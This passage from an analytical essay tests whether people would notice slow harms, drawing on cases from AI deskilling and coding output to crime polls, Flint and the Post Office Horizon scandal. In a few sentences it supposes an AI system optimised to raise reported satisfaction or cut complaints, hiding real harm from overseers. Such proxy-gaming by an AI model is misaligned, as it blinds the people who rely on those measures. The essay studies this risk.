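A comment published with the study and quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Whether AI, a heavier workload or something else was responsible, the fall is a difficulty for the detection objection, because patients couldn't have felt a fall of this size and only an unusually careful doctor would have suspected it.

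Losing a skill doesn't always leave people worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. If the system were always on, a doctor's unaided skill would matter less, but it would still matter when the system failed or when someone needed to check whether the system was getting worse.

### More code than software

A measure can also rise much faster than an outcome without anyone's life getting worse. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and followed both for 30 weeks.

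With every generation of tools combined, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to a program), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions that people can use). A manager who counted commits would think output had nearly tripled.

The gap was wide for each kind of tool:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Releases |
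|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases, and each stage combines the output of the previous one with more human work. If output at one stage grows by a factor *G*, and human work at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor

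*G*′ = (0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

They chose the numbers to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The exponent reflects how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort such as reviewing it. Even if *G* were infinite, *G*′ would be only about 1.59. Applying the formula at all five later stages gives a limit of about 1.09, so unlimited code would produce only about 9 percent more releases. Agents do better because they also help with some of the later stages.

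Developers' impressions of how much AI helps seem to match the early stages of software work better than the final ones. Workers in METR's survey typically said that AI made them about three times as fast, which is close to the increase in commits and far above the increase in releases. The comparison is only rough because the survey covered different people from the commit and release data, but it makes sense that people would judge their productivity by the work in front of them.

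The gap was wider still in how much people used the software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Early downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat. Early downloads of new Chrome extensions fell, continuing a decline that began before coding agents arrived.

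This isn't a decline in real outcomes, because developers released more software than before and nobody had to download the apps that attracted no audience. Flat usage also doesn't prove that the new apps were bad. People have limited time and attention, and a good app may take more than three months to attract users. Demirer and colleagues can't rule out these explanations, since they could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. They also didn't cover the software that companies build for their own use.

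The developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI either, and they may adopt a new tool just before a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. Commits rose by about 23 percent in the long run after developers adopted one and hardly at all after they adopted the other, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the 180 percent. The difference between commits and releases may shrink as AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing that people still do.

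## Surveys and long records of health, safety, wealth and relationships

The trials and usage records covered weeks or months, but the decline in the whimper story takes years. Pollsters have asked some of the same questions for decades, and researchers can compare the answers about health, safety and wealth with independent records.

### Health

People know a surprising amount about their own health. In the late 1980s, American researchers asked 14,937 middle-aged people to rate their health, then followed them for a median of 27.7 years. *Self-Rated Health in Middle Age and Risk of Hospitalizations and Death* reports how many died during that time.

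| Rating at the start | Share of people | Died during follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 34% | 39% |
| Good | 47% | 51% |
| Fair | 16% | 67% |
| Poor | 3% | 83% |

People who rated their health worse still had higher rates of hospitalization and death after the researchers adjusted for demographic factors and medical history. They seem to have known something about their health that their histories didn't contain. *Health Risk or Resource?* (Bopp, Braun and colleagues, 2012) followed 8,251 people in Switzerland for about 30 years and still found the link after adjusting for smoking, medication, blood pressure, blood sugar and other factors. According to *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India*, a well-known 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini found that people's own ratings improved predictions of who would die in the great majority of the studies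 it covered. But six of the 26 studies of older adults reviewed in *Self-Rated Health as a Predictor of Mortality in Older Adults* (Dramé, Cantegrit and Godaert, 2023) found no association.

This is good evidence for the objection's first premise, that people feel real outcomes directly. But the studies compare people with one another, so they don't test the second premise, which is about change. Suppose polluted air raised everyone's risk of death by a tenth. People in fair health would still die sooner than people in good health, so the ratings would predict deaths about as well as before, even if nobody had noticed the pollution.

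People also judge their health less accurately when the question is about a particular disease. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's self-reports with their diagnostic test results for hypertension and lung disease, two of the main causes of death in India. The self-reports substantially understated both. A person can judge her general health fairly well without knowing that her blood pressure is dangerously high.

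Comparisons of reported illness can even rank groups in the wrong order. Wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates and life expectancy show that poorer people are in worse health, according to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 2002 that people also report more illness in places with better health and schooling. He used the term "positional objectivity" for what a person can correctly observe from a given position, which may still mislead her about the world. A villager who has coughed since childhood, whose neighbors cough too, and who has never met a doctor may honestly answer that she isn't ill.

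In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) tried to separate people's health from how they describe it by comparing older Indians' ratings of their own health with more objective signs of disability and illness. They found that the region where a woman lived generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health. Two women with the same disabilities might therefore rate their health differently because they live in different regions.

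The same difficulty arises over time. *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India* found that reported illness doubled between 1995 and 2014, and that reported cardiovascular disease rose almost sevenfold. Some of the increase was probably real, but people with more schooling, or who see more about health in the media, may report more illness even if they aren't sicker. People who see doctors more often also learn of more diseases. If that works in reverse, reported illness would fall if a health service stopped testing for hypertension. The country would then look healthier in patients' own reports as well as in the official figures.

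### Crime in the country and crime nearby

The United States has two national measures of crime. The FBI compiles the crimes that police forces record. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, interviewers ask people about attacks and thefts they have suffered, including any they didn't report to the police. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that police learned of only about 48 percent of violent incidents and 30 percent of property crimes that year. The survey leaves out murder because it relies on interviews with victims.

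When pollsters ask about crime in the country as a whole, most people get the direction wrong. Between 2005 and 2025, the violent crime rate in police records fell by 32.8 percent and the property crime rate by 56 percent, according to USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026). Yet Lopez and Graham (2026) calculate in *Perception and Reality* that from 2005 to 2024, an average of 69 percent of Americans told Gallup there was more crime in the country than a year earlier. Someone who heard only these false alarms would have concluded that the country had been getting more dangerous for twenty years.

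The objector can discount these answers, because nobody experiences crime in a whole country. A fairer test is what people say about their own area. Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions* reports that in October 2025, 49 percent of Americans called crime in the country extremely or very serious, but only 12 percent said so of their own area. The gap has averaged 43 percentage points over 25 years. Similarly, in AP-NORC's *Most say crime is a major problem in America's cities* (2025), two-thirds of people called crime a major problem nationally, and about a fifth called it one in their own community.

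Gallup explains the gap much as the objector would. People can check what they hear about local crime against their own experience, but most of what they know about crime elsewhere comes from the media. Political loyalties also seem to affect people's views of local crime less than their views of national crime. In the same poll, 65 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats called national crime very serious. For local crime, the figures were 11 and 9 percent.

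The parties agree about how bad local crime is, but they disagree sharply about whether it is getting worse, and the second premise depends on people's ability to tell. In 2022, 73 percent of Republicans but only 42 percent of Democrats told Gallup that crime in their area had risen. The Republican figure had jumped from 38 to 67 percent in October 2021, in the first of these polls after Joe Biden became president, while the Democratic figure hardly moved. The FBI's recent report of a sharp rise in murders probably doesn't explain the difference, since people in both parties could hear that news. It is also unlikely that Republicans' own streets changed so much in a year when Democrats' streets didn't. Many people apparently answered a question about their neighborhood based on what they believed about the country.

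### When the two crime measures disagreed

The murder rate rose by 31 percent from 2019 to 2020. Lopez and Graham report that over the same period, the share of people who said crime had risen in their area fell from 43 to 38 percent, and fewer people were afraid to walk alone at night.

People may have missed the rise in murder because few of them know a victim. They may still have been right about the crimes they were likely to encounter, because other serious violence was becoming less common. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (2026) reports that the combined rate of rape, robbery and aggravated assault in the victimization survey fell from 8.6 per 1,000 people in 2018 to 5.6 in 2021.

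In 2022, that rate jumped to 9.8 per 1,000, and a record 56 percent of people said local crime had risen. But the FBI's violent crime rate, which is compiled from police records, stayed between 3.7 and 4.0 per 1,000 throughout the decade. An official who trusted the police figures would have dismissed the public's complaints, and the interviews suggest that this would have been a mistake. Victims' failure to report crimes doesn't explain the disagreement, because the rate of crimes that victims said the police knew about followed a similar pattern to the overall rate.

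This is the crime data's best support for the objection, but it has several problems. The pandemic disrupted interviewing in 2020, so the low starting point may be unreliable. Police forces were changing how they reported crime to the FBI, and USAFacts warns that the 2021 figures aren't comparable with other years. Also, Republicans' alarm about local crime jumped in 2021, when the survey's rate was still at its lowest, so at least part of the public was alarmed before there was much to notice.

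The survey has trouble detecting small changes. In 2024 its main figures came from 109,341 people, half the usual number, because the other half were testing a new questionnaire. The estimated rate for all violent crime was 23.3 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 20.3 to 26.3. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that police records showed violent crime other than homicide falling by about 5 percent that year. The survey showed no significant change in serious violence, but she thinks its sample was too small and its response rate too low to settle the matter. If a survey of 109,000 people can't detect a 5 percent change, a resident can't detect one from her own experience. About 1.45 percent of people were victims of violence in 2024, so someone with 150 acquaintances would expect about two of them to be victims in a year.

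### What moves people's answers about crime

Lopez and Graham also looked at about 7,500 people's answers from 2009 to 2021 and the crime rates in their counties. People whose households had experienced more kinds of crime were more likely to say that local crime was rising. Each additional kind raised the odds by 56 percent, which would take a person's chance of saying so from 50 percent to about 61 percent.

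Direct experience therefore affects what people believe, as the objector would expect. But approving of the president lowered the odds by 36 percent, which would reduce the same person's chance from 50 to 39 percent. Presidential approval was about as strongly related to her view of local crime as a theft from her own home was. The influence could run both ways, since people may approve of a president because they think crime is falling.

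Once the analysis included everything else, the county's property crime rate made a significant difference but its violent crime rate did not. Property crimes were about seven times as common, so people had far more chances to encounter one or hear of one from a neighbor. This fits the calculation that people can notice a change in a common harm much sooner than in a rare one.

In the newest figures, people's views of crime seem to match the measured trend much better. The violent crime rate in police records fell by 9.7 percent in 2025. Preliminary results from the victimization survey show serious violence falling by 25 percent, according to The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds*. Gallup found that the share of people who said local crime was rising dropped from 49 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. It was 33 percent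 in October 2026. The share who said national crime was rising has dropped from 77 percent in 2023 to 46 percent.

The public seems to have noticed a real improvement, until one separates the parties.

| Share saying national crime rose | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 90% | 35% |
| Democrats | 29% | 45% |

These figures come from *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026). Everyone lived through the same fall in crime, but Democrats became more likely to say that crime was rising. Most of the Republican change came soon after Donald Trump returned to office. By October 2025 the Republican figure had already fallen to just over half, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Asher found only 5 of the last 32 surveyed years in which members of the president's party were more likely than the other party's to say that crime was rising. The public's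 average answer can therefore move toward the truth for reasons that have little to do with crime.

Some of the complaints may concern things that neither measure counts. The FBI's violent and property crime rates cover offenses such as robbery, assault, burglary and car theft, but Americans worry most about identity theft and scams. At least occasionally, 70 percent worry about identity theft, 55 percent about scams, 37 percent about burglary and 22 percent about being murdered. If fraud increased while burglary fell, a person who said crime was rising could be right about her own life, even though the official figures would seem to show that she was wrong. Asher also notes that Gallup doesn't define "crime" for the people it asks.

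### Feeling poorer in a good economy

Measures of living costs seem to have had an omission of this kind. In 2023, American output was high, inflation was falling and employment was growing, yet consumers remained gloomy, according to *Borrowing costs weakened consumer sentiment in 2023* (Ansell, 2024). The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, based on a household survey, had fallen after the pandemic to its lowest level on record, according to *The True Cost of Living* (Summers, Bolhuis and Cramer, 2024). Either people were wrong about their own finances or the indicators had missed something.

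*The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living* (Bolhuis, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the indicators missed the cost of borrowing. Americans buy houses and cars with loans, but the official price index leaves out the interest. Fortune (2024) quotes the paper's calculation that the interest payment on a new 30-year mortgage for the average house had more than tripled since 2021.

For example, suppose a buyer could have borrowed $300,000 at 3 percent in 2021 and paid about $9,000 in interest in the first year. If she later has to borrow $400,000 at 7 percent because the price of the house and the interest rate have both risen, she pays about $28,000. The index wouldn't include any of that interest, but she would notice it in her monthly payments.

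Bolhuis and colleagues built alternative measures of inflation that included borrowing costs. These accounted for almost three quarters of the gap between consumer sentiment in 2023 and the level the usual indicators predicted. Changes in interest rates were also strongly correlated with sentiment gaps in other countries. There was little evidence abroad to support explanations specific to the United States.

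This supports two premises of the objection. People felt worse off while the numbers looked good, and many could say why. Their concern about borrowing costs was the highest since the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates to fight inflation. Consumers had identified a large part of the cause before economists adjusted their measures to include it.

The explanation could still be partly wrong. Bolhuis and colleagues constructed their measures after the gap had appeared, and someone who tries enough alternatives can often find one that fits. Central banks also raise interest rates in response to inflation, so the countries where rates rose most may also be those where prices rose most. Lower inflation doesn't bring those prices back down. If prices rise by 9 percent one year and 4 percent the next, inflation has more than halved, but shopping costs 13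 percent more than it did two years earlier. People who remembered the old prices might have been unhappy even if interest rates had never changed. And someone who had already fixed her mortgage rate paid no more interest on it than before, so something else must have made her gloomy, perhaps knowing that she could no longer afford to move.

Even if borrowing costs explain most of the gap, people notice those costs unusually easily. A lender bills them for an exact amount every month and takes the house if they don't pay. People wouldn't get the same warning if their pension were losing value. Nor would the investor in Christiano's story, whose shares look better every year while he loses control of what they pay for.

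The discovery also depended on two measures disagreeing. Economists looked for a missing cost because the sentiment survey didn't match the price index, and nobody had been optimizing the economy to improve the survey's results. If a system had learned to raise people's reported satisfaction, the two measures would have agreed, and economists would have had less reason to look.

### Relationships and the illusion of moral decline

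People's judgments of their relationships are harder to check for accuracy. Researchers can use death registers to see whether people who call themselves healthy live longer, but they have no similar record of how close a friendship is. They can ask people whether they feel lonely, or have them keep diaries of how much time they spend alone, but these two measures can move in opposite directions without either being wrong. Someone who leaves a crowded flat may spend more time alone and feel less lonely, and someone in a bad marriage may feel lonely every evening despite having company.

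So a rise in time spent alone wouldn't settle whether relationships had got worse. Loneliness scores could also stay steady while relationships got worse, if people came to expect less of their friends.

Surveys have long recorded what people think about how others behave in general. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) combined old and new surveys, with about 12.5 million responses in total, and found that people in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining. People have believed this for at least 70 years. They think this is because individuals become less moral as they age and because each new generation is less moral than the last.

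Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at how people rated the morality of their contemporaries in different years. If people had been getting worse, those ratings should have fallen, but they hadn't, so Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is an illusion. The Harvard Gazette (2023) goes further in its account of the study, saying that kindness, honesty and civility have been stable or may even have increased in recent decades.

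Their explanation combines two biases. People hear a disproportionate amount about current bad behavior, partly because the media report it. Bad events also lose much of their emotional force in memory, so the past seems better than it did at the time. A person with both biases would perceive a decline in any year, even one in which everyone behaved slightly better than before.

If the explanation is right, people should perceive less of a decline when the biases have less influence. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested this by asking about people whom the respondents knew well and about people who had lived before the respondents were born. The perceived decline weakened, disappeared or reversed in these cases. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* describes an independent replication of one of the studies, on whether people believe that morality is declining, and gives that study full marks for replicability.

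The result for people they knew well gives the objection some support, because it suggests that direct experience causes fewer false alarms than the news does. But people choose their friends, so someone who drops every friend who treats her badly could truthfully say that her remaining friends treat her well, even if people in general were becoming less kind.

Some people may also be reporting a real change that they dislike. The philosopher Sommers (2023) speculates that people might become more morally conservative as they age, while each younger generation tolerates a wider range of behavior. Older people could then see moral decline in the same changes that younger people see as progress. If he is right, an old man who says that morality has declined since his youth remembers the past correctly but is judging people by the standards of his youth, which they no longer share.

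### Standards that move

The level ratings are also hard to interpret, because people probably judge their contemporaries by the behavior they are used to. If behavior got slightly worse each year and people's standards fell with it, their ratings would stay about the same, as the model of a moving baseline predicts for any slow, steady decline. Level ratings are therefore compatible with both stable morality and a slow decline. To tell the two apart, researchers would need something they had counted the same way throughout, such as how often strangers return a lost wallet.

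The crime surveys contain a possible example of a moving standard. Since the 1960s, Gallup has asked people whether there is any area within a mile of their home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. In 2024, 35 percent said yes, the same share as in 1968. Lopez and Graham compare these answers with the victimization survey. When violence peaked in the 1990s, the survey recorded 79.8 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, and 43 percent of people were afraid. By 2024 the victimization rate had fallen by 71 percent, to 23.3, but the share of people who were afraid had fallen by only about a fifth.

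People may have become used to safer streets and started to fear places that wouldn't have worried them in the 1990s. But the question could also produce this result without any change in standards. People answer yes if *any* area within a mile frightens them, so someone with one bad street nearby would say yes even if the other streets had become much safer. People who avoid that street would also have little chance to learn that it had improved.

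A moving baseline can't explain why most people kept saying that national crime was rising while it fell. If they had compared crime with what they were used to, they would have noticed a small improvement each year. They reported the opposite, which suggests that they were relying on something other than their memory of past crime, such as the news or their opinion of the government. Pollsters who want to know whether conditions are getting worse therefore have to allow for people overlooking a slow change in their own surroundings and also reporting a change in the country that isn't happening.

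People can also be harmed by a condition they have gotten used to, as Moore and colleagues found with extreme temperatures. Indians with undiagnosed lung disease may think their breathlessness is normal, but it still limits how far they can walk. An objector could fairly reply that these people are suffering and that a good interviewer could find out by asking what they can no longer do. But the interviewer would have to know to ask that, and she would need answers from an earlier year, or from people elsewhere who breathe more easily, to see that anything was wrong.

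The table compares the four domains that the objection relies on.

| Domain | What people feel directly | What they know through reports | How well the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Pain, weakness and a general sense of being well or ill | High blood pressure, early disease and whether illness is becoming more common | Well for comparing people within one population, badly for specific diseases and for comparisons between rich and poor |
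| Safety | Crimes against their own household and streets that frighten them | The murder rate and the national trend | Badly for the national trend and unevenly for the local one; people did report more local crime in 2022, when interviews with victims also showed an increase |
| Wealth | Prices, loan payments and how hard it is to find work | Inflation, economic growth and the value of a pension | Badly after 2021, apparently in large part because the price index left out borrowing costs that people felt |
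| Relationships | Loneliness, quarrels and how their friends treat them | How people in general treat each other | Mostly unknown, because nearly every measure is itself someone's report; beliefs about general moral decline don't match yearly ratings |

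## Cases where measurements and lived conditions came apart

Surveys can show that people's impressions differ from official figures, but unlike case histories, they can't show what happens when people insist on their impressions and officials insist on the figures. Patients in an English hospital, residents of Flint in Michigan and people running British post offices noticed something was wrong while the authorities' records suggested otherwise. By contrast, rising deaths in midlife among white Americans and the damage from leaded petrol became visible only when researchers combined data on many people.

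### Neglect at a hospital that passed its checks

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust ran a public hospital in the English Midlands. CNTW's *Public Enquiry into the Mid Staffordshire Hospital and NHS Foundation Trust* (2016), an easy-read summary of the public inquiry, reports stories of patients whom staff didn't feed or clean properly. Patients can tell that they are hungry or dirty without seeing a statistic or remembering how the ward used to be.

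The inquiry covered January 2005 to March 2009. During that time the trust was seeking foundation status, which gives English hospitals more independence, and the regional health authority and the Department of Health scrutinized it in preparation. Local scrutiny committees and public involvement groups, which were meant to represent patients, also missed the systemic failings, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013).

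The system of checks was part of the problem. Full Fact's *First, do no harm* explains that one regulator looked at the trust's clinical standards and another at its finances, and that hospitals also rated their own strengths and weaknesses. Managers could have jeopardized the application by admitting to a serious weakness, so the self-ratings were least trustworthy when there was one to report.

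Robert Francis, the barrister who led the inquiry, mainly blamed the trust's board for not listening to patients, not correcting deficiencies and tolerating poor standards. HFMA's *The Francis report* quotes his view that this came partly from a focus on national access targets (targets for how quickly patients get treatment). A hospital could meet such a target by quickly moving patients to a ward with too few nurses. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, something similar happens when resources are limited and the proxy leaves out nursing care.

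The truth came out partly because people paid attention to the hospital's mortality rates, but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining. Mortality rates compare deaths with the number expected among similar patients. If a hospital had 1,150 deaths in a year instead of an expected 1,000, the excess would be nearly five standard errors, too large to put down to chance. Families could tell whether a relative had been hungry, but not whether his death was one of the extra 150.

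According to Green's *Mid Staffordshire public inquiry*, the Department of Health commissioned Francis in 2009 to investigate the high number of deaths at the Mid Staffordshire trust. His first report, in 2010, found that the trust had failed many patients over a sustained period. The period he examined had begun about five years earlier. His second inquiry, into the bodies that should have intervened, reported in February 2013 and made 290 recommendations.

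The case supports the objection's claims that people notice and that a few stubborn people can be enough. But officials could easily discount them for years because even good hospitals get complaints.

### What Flint's residents could and couldn't notice

In April 2014, Flint switched its water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River. Residents soon complained that the water was discolored, smelled bad and gave them rashes. Officials pointed to tests that the water had passed.

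A city's water can pass a test for lead while some homes have dangerous levels. Under the federal rule, a water system had to act if more than a tenth of the samples contained over 15 parts per billion of lead. If a city tested 100 homes, ten could have had any amount of lead without the city having to act. Someone in one of those ten homes might hear, truthfully, that the city's water met the standard and reasonably but wrongly conclude that her own water was safe.

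General Motors also noticed that the water was corroding its parts, and by about October 2014 it had said it could no longer use the water, according to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *Flint Water Crisis Report*. The corrosion was a better clue to the main danger than the rashes were, because water that corrodes engine parts can also corrode lead pipes.

Lead dissolved in water has no color, taste or smell, so Flint's residents were complaining about other faults. They were right that the water was bad, but they couldn't have noticed the lead that later made Flint famous. If the river water had been equally corrosive but clear and odorless, they would have had much less reason to complain, and outsiders less reason to test it. This weakens Flint as an example for the objection. A system trained to reduce complaints about water would remove the color and smell first, and people would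 lose their warning about the lead.

Outside researchers sampled the water, and a local pediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, analyzed children's blood tests. On September 29, 2015, the Detroit Free Press published an analysis of the blood tests, the county issued a health advisory, and the governor's office told two state departments to consider emergency responses. The state health department confirmed Hanna-Attisha's analysis two days later. On October 16, about 18 months after the switch, Flint went back to Detroit's water.

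The two-day turnaround overstates the influence of the statistics, because residents and outside experts had already been pressing the state for months. Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016) quotes an official task force's finding that the governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from state agencies despite those complaints. The office changed course only when the agencies acknowledged the problem. *Flint Water Advisory Says Crisis is a 'Story of Government Failure'* (Rankin, 2016) reports that the task force also praised the citizens who had forced the issue. Their complaints gave people a reason to test, but the state didn't give way until better measurements supported them.

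The city returned to its old supply, but children had already drunk the river water. The city didn't declare an emergency until December, two months after it had corrected the immediate cause.

### Shortfalls that never existed

Around September 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by a company that is now part of Fujitsu. Contractors known as postmasters ran many of the branches as small businesses, and the Post Office held them liable for apparent losses.

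*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) explains that the cash and stock in a branch were supposed to match Horizon's figures at the start of each four- or five-week period. Horizon then recorded every transaction and calculated what the branch should have at the end.

Suppose a branch starts with £20,000 in cash, takes in £50,000 and pays out £45,000. The postmaster should count £25,000. If Horizon records one £1,000 payment from a customer twice, its expected total will be £26,000, and the branch will appear to be £1,000 short. The postmaster sees the discrepancy as soon as she counts the cash. But she relies on Horizon for the amount she should have, so she can't tell from her count whether someone has taken £1,000 or the money never existed.

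Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon was introduced, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that the system could show false losses and gains. The inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, that the original version could make such errors. Yet for as long as that version was in use, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." At the 2019 trial it still blamed the shortfalls on carelessness, fault or criminality by the postmasters.

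A large number of postmasters said that when they called the helpdesk, it made them feel that nobody else had the problem. This could mislead even a careful person. Suppose a postmaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the software caused her shortfall. If it did, other branches would probably have trouble too, so she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the helpdesk would call her case unique. If the software is sound, she puts that chance at 90 percent. After the call, her probability that the software is at fault should be

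(0.1 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.045.

Her reasoning is fine, but the helpdesk has given her false evidence. Talking to one other postmaster in the same position would have exposed it. The helpdesk could see the pattern much more easily than any caller, since it heard from branches all over the country. Before an audit in October 2008, it received 256 calls about transactions and balancing from a single postmistress, Jacqueline McDonald. She had run her branch for less than two years, so she must have averaged more than ten calls a month.

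The inquiry describes how some postmasters suspected their own employees, or relatives who helped in the branch, and sometimes disciplined them. Everyone could see the shortfall, but nobody had stolen the money. The objection's first premise, that people feel real outcomes directly, held in these branches, but its third, that they can find the source of the problem, often failed.

Martin Griffiths had no trouble with the accounts until about 2009, when shortfalls began to mount. His sister tried to convince him that other postmasters had the same problem and told him about their campaign, but he was too depressed to respond. He and his family paid the Post Office very large sums, including his parents' savings of about £62,000. He took his own life in 2013. Families attribute at least 13 suicides to Horizon, although the inquiry could not establish the cause definitively.

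### How the courts added to the evidence

About 1,000 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data. Prosecutors used the data as proof that money was missing, then argued that only dishonesty could explain the loss. Many innocent defendants also had good reason to plead guilty, because a plea to false accounting could spare them the prison sentence that would probably follow a conviction for theft. McDonald admitted false accounting and later theft, on her barrister's advice, and received 18 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

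An outsider who doubted Horizon would therefore have found hundreds of convictions, some with confessions, that seemed to show it was right. But the convictions all depended on the accuracy of the system in dispute, so they didn't independently confirm it, and a guilty plea could reflect fear of prison as easily as guilt. Between 50 and 60 people were prosecuted without being convicted, but the Post Office kept bringing cases in England and Wales until 2013.

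Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009, ten years after Horizon's rollout began. By 2016 they had about 555 claimants, enough for a group lawsuit, and in December 2019 they won. The court found Horizon "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). The transcript of the High Court's *Post Office Group Litigation* (2019) records the judge's "very grave concerns" about whether Fujitsu employees had told earlier courts the truth about known faults. He sent the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

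By the end of September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The 555 claimants were about 4 percent of that number. Some of the others had lost small sums and may not have thought a lawsuit worthwhile, and some may have believed for years that the mistake was their own. The number of people who complain together can be far smaller than the number harmed.

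The full history of who knew what has not been published yet. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was some months from completing the inquiry's five remaining volumes. The individual stories in the first volume come mostly from the victims' own evidence, which the Post Office didn't challenge. Williams made no findings about exactly what happened in each case, so some details are uncertain, but the existence of false shortfalls doesn't depend on them. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the police hope to have their case files ready in late 2027 or early 2028 if they can hire enough investigators.

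### A rise in deaths that no family could see

In *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans in the 21st century* (2015), the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, while rates at those ages had fallen in other rich countries and among Black and Hispanic Americans. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease accounted for much of the rise.

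Families knew about their own losses but couldn't see the trend. If the yearly risk of death rose from 0.40 to 0.44 percent, someone with 150 acquaintances of that age would, by the earlier calculation, need about 1,400 years of observation before the rise and another 1,400 after it to detect the difference. A doctor or undertaker in a badly affected town might have suspected something much sooner from the number of overdoses, but couldn't have known that the same thing was happening across the country.

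Officials had been collecting death certificates throughout, but someone had to choose the right group to look at. Suppose mortality rises 10 percent in a group that accounts for a tenth of all deaths and falls 5 percent among everyone else. Total deaths still fall by 3.5 percent, so anyone looking only at the total would see good news. Nobody was hiding this pattern, but it took more than fifteen years to become widely known.

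Case and Deaton found that middle-aged white Americans were reporting worse health and more pain in surveys. An objector can fairly say that these people felt their lives getting worse and told interviewers so. But each person could report only on their own health, and the answers became evidence of a national problem once researchers compared them by age, race and year.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach pointed out that the statistics also needed correcting, because the average age within the 45-to-54 group had risen as the baby boom generation passed through it. An older group will have more deaths even if the risk at each age stays the same. Adjusting for this made the rise smaller, but the contrast with falling death rates elsewhere remained. Researchers still disagree about how much of the trend came from the supply of opioids and how much from worsening economic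 and social conditions. The cause has therefore taken longer to establish than the pattern, and there is no date on which anyone corrected the problem.

### A harm shared by nearly every child

Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. The danger of high doses was obvious by 1924, when workers making the additive became delirious and several died. Sales stopped for a time, then resumed after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban.

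The lead most children got from traffic wasn't enough to make them collapse. Researchers eventually found the harm by measuring lead in children's blood or shed baby teeth, testing their cognitive abilities, and following some groups for years. Children with more lead tended to do worse on the tests. They also tended to be poorer, so researchers had to adjust for family income and parents' education, and the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Blood tests helped identify the source, since average blood lead in the United States fell in the late 1970s as companies sold less lead in petrol.

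Suppose lead lowered every child's score by 5 points on an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15. A parent whose son scores 97 can't tell that he would have scored 102 without the lead. Across a country, though, the share of children who score below 70 would more than double, from about 2.3 to 4.8 percent, if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Unlike the midlife deaths, the effects of lead were common enough to notice. In a comparison of 72 exposed children with 72 otherwise similar unexposed children, the expected difference would be two standard errors. But there were hardly any unexposed children to compare with. If a whole town has the same exposure, its parents and teachers will mistake the effects for normal childhood, even if they compare observations.

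Intelligence tests could also hide the loss, because publishers periodically rescale them so that the average is 100, which removes any change that the whole population shares. On the old scales, scores rose in many countries for much of the leaded-petrol era, so even someone who avoided the rescaling could have concluded that children were doing fine. Neither direct experience nor a simple trend could show how well they would have done without lead. Countries began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, but drivers could still buy it somewhere until 2021, almost a century after the workers' deaths.

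### Comparing the delays

| Case | Harm began | Those affected noticed | Cause established | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid Staffordshire | By early 2005 | During their own or a relative's stay | 2009 to 2010 | No single date; Francis was still recommending reforms in 2013 |
| Flint | April 2014 | Within months, but not the lead itself | September to October 2015 | October 2015 for the water supply; the effects of exposure remained |
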